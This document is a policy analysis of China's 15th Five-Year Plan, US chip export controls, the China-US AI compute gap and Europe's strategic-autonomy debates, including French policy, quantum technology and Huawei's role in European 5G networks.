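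In March 2026 the National People's Congress adopted the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026–2030). Torres and Grjebine (2026) conclude from its text, in *Le 15e plan quinquennal chinois*, that China wants to dominate the technologies, industries and standards of the coming decades, not just grow faster. Courtial and Zhang (2026) write in *How is Europe responding to the eight pillars of the Chinese plan?*, a brief for the Jacques Delors Institute, that the plan's top priority is disruptive innovation, but that it continues the strategy Beijing began with "Made in China 2025" a decade ago. According to Chatham House (2026), the government intends to raise research spending by around 7%, presumably each year, as in the previous plan. Digital industries are to reach 12.5% of the economy. China had already overtaken the United States in research spending in 2024, according to Ifri's *Fragmented Europe*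 (2026).

The plan's obvious difficulty is money. In *China's Five-Year Plan bets on a risky new direction*, Yu (2025) asks whether China can pay for innovation without leaving ordinary households and the young unemployed behind. Julienne's yearbook chapter gives grounds for the same worry, as he found that the March 2025 stimulus package rightly targeted weak consumption and local government debt but was far too small.

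### How far behind China is

Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centers, has only about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI (November 2026) published this estimate in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei produces far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips do less work for the same energy. A comparison of two sites cannot represent both countries as a whole, but these two causes of the gap apply to any data center that Huawei equips.

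Huawei's chips are nonetheless in serious use. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (December 2026), DeepSeek said that month that the Ascend 950 already handled substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. Handling live traffic means answering users, which is easier to move to new hardware than training is, because in training a fault in a few chips can hold up all the rest.

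China trails the United States by much less in AI models than in hardware. The best Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones, although American labs have stronger models that they have not released. Artificial Analysis (November 2026), in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, ranked models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as the top three. Many customers do not need the best model. American companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash use Chinese models, which are cheap and easy to adapt, according to The Record (November 2026) in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*.

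Clever engineering and American hardware each partly explain this narrow gap. DeepSeek trained the model underlying R1 on Nvidia chips, and Chinese labs have rented more abroad, so a good Chinese model is weak evidence of self-reliance.

### Whether the controls slow China down

Two semiconductor professionals will probably give opposite answers when asked whether American restrictions work, Mathieu Duchâtel writes for the Institut Montaigne. Those who think the controls work can point to what Chinese companies still want to buy. Nvidia's H20 could move data in and out of memory faster than any Chinese chip of its time, according to an expert in The Decoder's *Former officials say Nvidia's H20 chip will aid China's military AI*. Memory speed matters because a chip has to read through the model's weights for every word or word fragment it produces. The H20 reads about 4,000 gigabytes a second,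 so it can read 80 gigabytes of weights at most 50 times a second, however fast it calculates. Twenty former security officials and experts opposed selling it to China for this reason, and warned that it beat even the more powerful H100 at some text generation tasks.

The Chinese AI lab Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses Nvidia chips entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times (November 2026), *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Moonshot has reason to exaggerate, but the large orders for H200s, against Beijing's wishes, also suggest that Chinese buyers do not yet consider Huawei's chips equal to Nvidia's.

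On the other side, Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* argues that the 2022 controls "turbocharged" China's drive for self-reliance, and that Beijing will not go back to depending on American chips just because Washington offers them again. Official behaviour in the summer of 2025 supports this. Digital Watch's *China pushes back on Nvidia chip sales, undercutting Trump's proposed export deal* describes private notices in which Chinese authorities questioned companies' purchases of H20s and promoted domestic alternatives. DeepSeek's work on Ascend chips is also the kind of result one would expect if Rhodium is right. The controls made the ambition more urgent and gave private companies a reason to share it, but they cannot have created it, since "Made in China 2025" is seven years older than the rules of October 2022.

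Julienne has not taken a side on whether chip export controls hold China back or push it to develop substitutes. He warns that China's quantum industry could lose essential technologies, which assumes that such losses do harm. But he also argues that Beijing's mineral embargo encourages customers to look for other suppliers, and the same reasoning would suggest that chip controls encourage China to find substitutes.

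Much of the disagreement comes from treating controls on chips and controls on chipmaking tools as the same thing. When Washington blocks Nvidia's chips, Chinese labs lose computing capacity, but Huawei gains customers who would otherwise have bought from its strongest competitor. When Washington and its allies block chipmaking tools, Huawei's suppliers cannot make enough good chips for those customers. Trump's H200 licences relax the restriction on chips but leave the one on tools in place. Ray Wang of the research company SemiAnalysis called this policy a "calibrated containment strategy" in The Star's *Does Trump's Nvidia chip flip reveal anxieties on both sides* (2026).

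The case for limits on chipmaking tools is the stronger of the two, because Huawei now has ample demand and still produces far fewer chips than Nvidia. That could change if Chinese firms learn to build advanced lithography machines, and the limits give them a strong reason to try.

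## Europe between Washington and Beijing

The limits on chipmaking tools work only while the Netherlands and Japan cooperate, so European governments have to decide how far to follow Washington. France has long promoted strategic autonomy, meaning Europe's ability to act on its own when it needs to. Julienne examines this policy most fully in the chapter on France that he and John Seaman wrote for *Quest for Strategic Autonomy*, the ETNC report edited by Esteban, Otero-Iglesias and colleagues (2025).

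### A stronger partner for a less reliable ally

Seaman and Julienne explain that Paris wanted autonomy to make Europe a more capable partner for the United States, never to leave the alliance. Trump's return upset this plan. His threats to take Greenland, his change of course on Ukraine and his tariffs moved Washington away from French interests. France has not moved closer to Beijing in response, because the two still disagree about trade, investment, democracy and the international order. Trump has also unintentionally helped Macron's case by demanding that Europeans take charge of their own defence, which is in line with what Macron has urged since 2017.

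In the chapter, Seaman and Julienne treat technology mainly as a question of dependence. They count export controls among the "unilateral tools" that Washington developed under Biden while pressing its allies to support its competition with China. They object to American rules binding companies outside the United States. They do not discuss whether the controls slow China down, and they never mention semiconductors.

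France supports de-risking, the EU policy of reducing dangerous dependence on China without ending trade with it. It has backed foreign investment screening, tools against foreign subsidies and extra duties on Chinese electric cars. It also expects to have a rare-earth supply chain, from processing to magnets and recycling, within three years. Until then, French industry needs Chinese materials and parts, so France also seeks Chinese investors. It limits Huawei's role in 5G but welcomed the company's plan to build its first European factory, in Alsace.

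These two policies towards Huawei are compatible because a factory in France is subject to French law, while equipment inside a phone network can give its maker continuing access to that network. But close trade gives Beijing ways to retaliate. After France supported the investigation into Chinese electric cars, China opened one into European brandies. France supplied 96% of Europe's brandy exports to China by volume. Beijing then alternately threatened and postponed tariffs on cognac. Seaman and Julienne write that China knows it has "a lever on Paris".

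French officials have tried to strengthen Europe, the American alliance and dialogue with Beijing "en même temps" (at the same time). Seaman and Julienne fear that this could become "ni, ni" (neither, nor), with France limiting its dealings with both powers and losing room to act. They see France looking to a stronger EU and to partners such as Japan and India, but observe that it is reluctant to give the EU more authority over security, including economic security, which is a serious problem for a policy that relies on Europe acting together.

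### From doubts about Beijing to doubts about Washington

In 2024 Julienne was mainly concerned that France had been naive about China. *Macron's China Policy* (Julienne 2024) compares two meetings between Macron and Xi. In April 2023 Macron went to China largely for business, made a show of his friendship with Xi and, on the way home, blamed the United States for tensions in East Asia. When Xi visited France a year later, Macron was cooler and talked about market access and unfair competition. Julienne welcomed the change but regretted that it had not come sooner. He argued that France needed more than good relations with Beijing and also had to restore the balance of power and prepare for a trade war it did not want.

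The next month he, Seaman and their colleague Céline Pajon published *France Adapts to an Era of Strategic Competition With China* (2024) with ISPI, on how France presents itself. Macron calls France a "balanced power" that offers an alternative to the confrontation between the United States and China. But worry about China did much to shape France's Indo-Pacific strategy, and the three researchers found that the label left other countries confused about what France wanted.

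Trump's second term turned Julienne's attention to Washington. He told Robertson in *Europe Tempted by Closer Relations With China Following Trump's Hostility* that he hoped European autonomy would now gain momentum because even NATO was in question. He also wanted more cooperation with China, "but on an equal footing". He thought Europe could insist on this because Chinese factories produce more than their home market can absorb and need European customers. He worried most about the car industry, where he estimated that roughly 3 million European jobs were at stake.

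Julienne told Bermingham, in *Trump-battered Europe eyes China with launch of diplomatic flurry to Beijing*, that he saw no readiness in Beijing to compromise, though many people expected it to court Europe as it had in 2017. In May 2025 he joined a ChinaFile discussion on how Trump's presidency would change EU-China relations. In his September chapter for Ifri's yearbook, he called Beijing's charm offensive a myth. Beijing had lifted its sanctions on members of the European Parliament in April, hoping to revive an investment agreement, but its rare-earth controls that month hurt European industry.

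Julienne (2026) defines autonomy most fully in *Emmanuel Macron in Japan and South Korea*. He argues that states should put their sovereignty first but accept that complete independence is an illusion. Middle powers should therefore multiply their "chosen dependencies", meaning cooperation with like-minded countries. He wants Europeans to work with Japan and South Korea on standards, production and supply chains for processors, memory, graphics cards, batteries and data centers. France and Japan already cooperate on refining and recycling critical minerals, and he sees room for South Korea to join.

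Less than a year earlier, he and Seaman had presented autonomy as a way to strengthen the American alliance. He now lists the United States with China and Russia among the powers on which Europeans and Asians depend too much, though he describes Russia and China as threats and the United States as an ally whose protection has become uncertain. The idea of chosen dependencies improves on the older slogan because it drops the impossible aim of doing without others and raises the practical question of which suppliers Europe could replace.

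### What he advises on quantum technology

Julienne gives his most specific technological advice to Europe in his quantum brief of October 2024. He first recommends that Europeans carefully scrutinise any partnership with or investment in China, because of the technology's military potential and the role of the Party and state. To do this, governments would need to know what their universities are doing, and often they don't. In their chapter on Germany for the ETNC report, Bernhard Bartsch and Claudia Wessling recount allegations that professors in Aachen took substantial funds for research with Chinese military institutions. The total Chinese funding for German research is unknown, partly because the universities have so much autonomy. Scrutiny could also prevent productive partnerships, such as the one that led to the encrypted video call between Beijing and Vienna.

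Second, he recommends that Europe keep up with applications and standards so that it does not rely entirely on foreign technology and rules. This would take steady funding, customers for European products and engineers with time to sit on technical committees. EU governments have agreed to build a shared quantum communication network, EuroQCI, which could provide some of the first customers. The main international standards bodies set up a joint committee on quantum technologies in 2024.

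Finally, he suggests that Europe could help keep American and Chinese norms from splitting apart. This may be the hardest of the three recommendations, because both powers would have to keep negotiating in the same committees, and Europe would need good enough technology to have influence there. It also conflicts somewhat with the first recommendation, because engineers have to share some of their knowledge to agree on a standard.

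### Huawei in Europe's 5G networks

European operators had bought Huawei equipment for years before most governments considered it a danger. A mobile network consists mainly of a radio network, whose antennas and base stations exchange signals with phones, and a core, which identifies subscribers, tracks their phones' locations and routes calls and data. After the sale, the supplier still provides software updates and often remote maintenance.

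A hostile supplier could use this access to copy records of who contacts whom and from where, even when encryption hides the content. It could also send an update that shuts base stations down, or stop providing updates and spare parts. Inspecting the code once cannot rule this out, since every update changes the code.

There is no public proof that Huawei has sabotaged a European network for Beijing, and the company says it would not. In 2019 the board that oversaw British inspections of Huawei's code reported serious defects, but British cybersecurity officials did not attribute them to the Chinese state. The argument against Huawei rests on what Beijing could demand. A 2017 Chinese law requires organisations to support intelligence work, and a Chinese company that refuses has no independent court to protect it.

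In January 2020 the EU agreed on its 5G Toolbox, which recommends that governments assess how vulnerable each supplier is to pressure from a foreign state, keep high-risk suppliers out of sensitive parts of the network, such as the core, and make sure that operators do not depend on a single supplier. The Toolbox is not binding, and by June 2023 only ten of the 27 member states had used their powers to restrict or exclude high-risk suppliers.

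France had acted earlier, achieving much of the effect of a ban on Huawei without announcing one. A law of August 2019 requires operators to get the prime minister's authorisation, valid for up to eight years, for 5G equipment. The law does not name Huawei or China. In 2020 the head of the national cybersecurity agency said there would be no total ban, but he encouraged operators not already using Huawei to avoid it. Bouygues Telecom said it would have to remove 3,000 Huawei antennas by 2028.

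Germany reached an agreement with its mobile operators only in July 2024. They have to remove Huawei and ZTE components from their 5G cores by the end of 2026 and replace the two companies' management software in the rest of the network by the end of 2029, but they can keep the antennas. The agreement deals with the most dangerous forms of access but leaves operators dependent on Huawei for hardware and spare parts. The consultancy Strand Consult estimated in 2022 that Huawei had supplied 59% of Germany's 5G radio equipment, compared with 57% for 4G.

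The research firm Dell'Oro estimated that Huawei's share of mobile equipment sales outside China fell by two percentage points in 2020, to about 20%, while that of the Swedish company Ericsson rose by two points, to 35%. European rules can explain only part of this small shift, because American sanctions were also disrupting Huawei's chip supply that year.

In January 2026 the European Commission proposed binding rules in a revised Cybersecurity Act, which Charalambous and Michael (2026), in *The spotlight on suppliers*, call the natural next step after the Toolbox. According to Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026), the Commission or at least three member states could request an EU-wide assessment of supply-chain risks. After the EU published a list of high-risk suppliers, mobile operators would have at most 36 months to remove those suppliers' components from key parts of their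 networks. The draft covers 18 critical sectors, according to a Chinese trade body whose objections appear in Global Times' *Chinese businesses warn EU's proposed cybersecurity and industrial bills violate WTO rules* (2026).

European operators object too. The heads of 17 telecoms companies warned that replacing equipment could use up the money for new networks, as the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily reported with evident approval in October 2026. Member states have asked for a more flexible deadline based on the security risk and the available alternatives, according to Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers*. In late November they reportedly also dropped a provision for designating whole countries as cybersecurity risks, because they feared Chinese trade retaliation. Kitson (2026) notes in *EU withdraws plan to designate countries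 such as China* that the provision could have applied to any non-EU country.

Huawei still faces exclusion under the draft, and governments have yet to agree on a final text with the European Parliament. The deadline probably matters more to the company than the missing country label, because operators replace radio equipment about every ten years anyway. A long enough delay would let them use Huawei's equipment until it wears out.

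Julienne appears to have made no substantial comment of his own on Huawei since 2019.

### Obstacles to autonomy

The retreat over country designations shows how hard it is for 27 governments to accept a risk together. Esteban and colleagues find that support for strategic autonomy is growing in most of the countries they cover, but that national approaches to economic security are inconsistent. Germany voted against the duties on Chinese electric cars that France supported, and in 2023 it allowed the Chinese state company COSCO to buy into a Hamburg port terminal. Estonia, whose first concern is Russia, still puts the American alliance ahead of trade disputes. In 2026 governments also disagreed with the Commission, which refused to host a summit with China unless Xi came in person. A French diplomat told Barkin that the refusal was a mistake, as he reports in *What Xi-Trump means for Europe*.

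Julienne partly answers this in the yearbook chapter, where he saw Paris, Berlin and London moving closer together on de-risking. He cited German Chancellor Friedrich Merz's promise to pursue it, but warned that members of Merz's coalition held different views on China. The Cybersecurity Act is fairly consistent with this account, because governments kept the means to exclude suppliers but gave up the provision most likely to anger Beijing. France's own approach is inconsistent, however. An opinion article in the South China Morning Post pointed out that on his December 2025 visit to China, Macron sought Chinese investment in electric vehicles, batteries and solar power, the same industries he wants Europe to shield.

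ASML, Europe's most important chip company, would face American pressure even if Europe were more united. Its lithography machines contain American technology, including light sources that ASML makes in San Diego, so Washington can claim authority over their sale to China. It did so in October 2023 for two models that Dutch rules did not yet cover. The Dutch government took over the licensing of those models in September 2024 but did not loosen the restriction. China accounted for about 36% of ASML's sales that year, so these decisions are expensive for the company.

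Clingendael (2025), the Dutch institute that contributed the ETNC report's chapter on the Netherlands, recommends that the country strengthen its policy through multilateral work, especially within the EU. Washington would find it harder to pressure 27 governments than one. But licensing decisions belong to national governments, and France is not the only one that guards such powers. Julienne's idea of cooperation with Japan might help, since Tokyo came under the same pressure in 2023 and American chip factories also need Japanese and Dutch machines. He does not apply the idea to export controls himself, and it would require both governments to bargain hard with the United States, which protects them.

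Europe depends on the United States for the best AI models and on China for the best models that anyone can download. Bartsch and Wessling warn that the race between the two powers could leave Europe "caught in the middle". Europe already faced this risk in January 2025, when the departing Biden administration announced caps on AI chip exports to most of the world and exempted only ten of the EU's 27 members. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, before companies had to comply.

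Europe has some AI capacity of its own. The French company Mistral develops AI models, and ASML became its largest shareholder in September 2025 by investing €1.3 billion. Seaman writes for Ifri that Paris wants to build up European skills in AI and digital infrastructure, which limits how closely it can work with China. Some Chinese models are riskier to rely on than others. A company that has downloaded one can keep using it if Beijing stops exports, whereas a foreign provider can switch off an online service at any time.

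Chips are a harder problem because the partners Julienne proposes, South Korea and Japan, could supply memory and chipmaking tools, but neither has a rival to Nvidia or TSMC. A dependency is only "chosen" if there is an alternative, and Europe does not yet have one for the most advanced AI chips.
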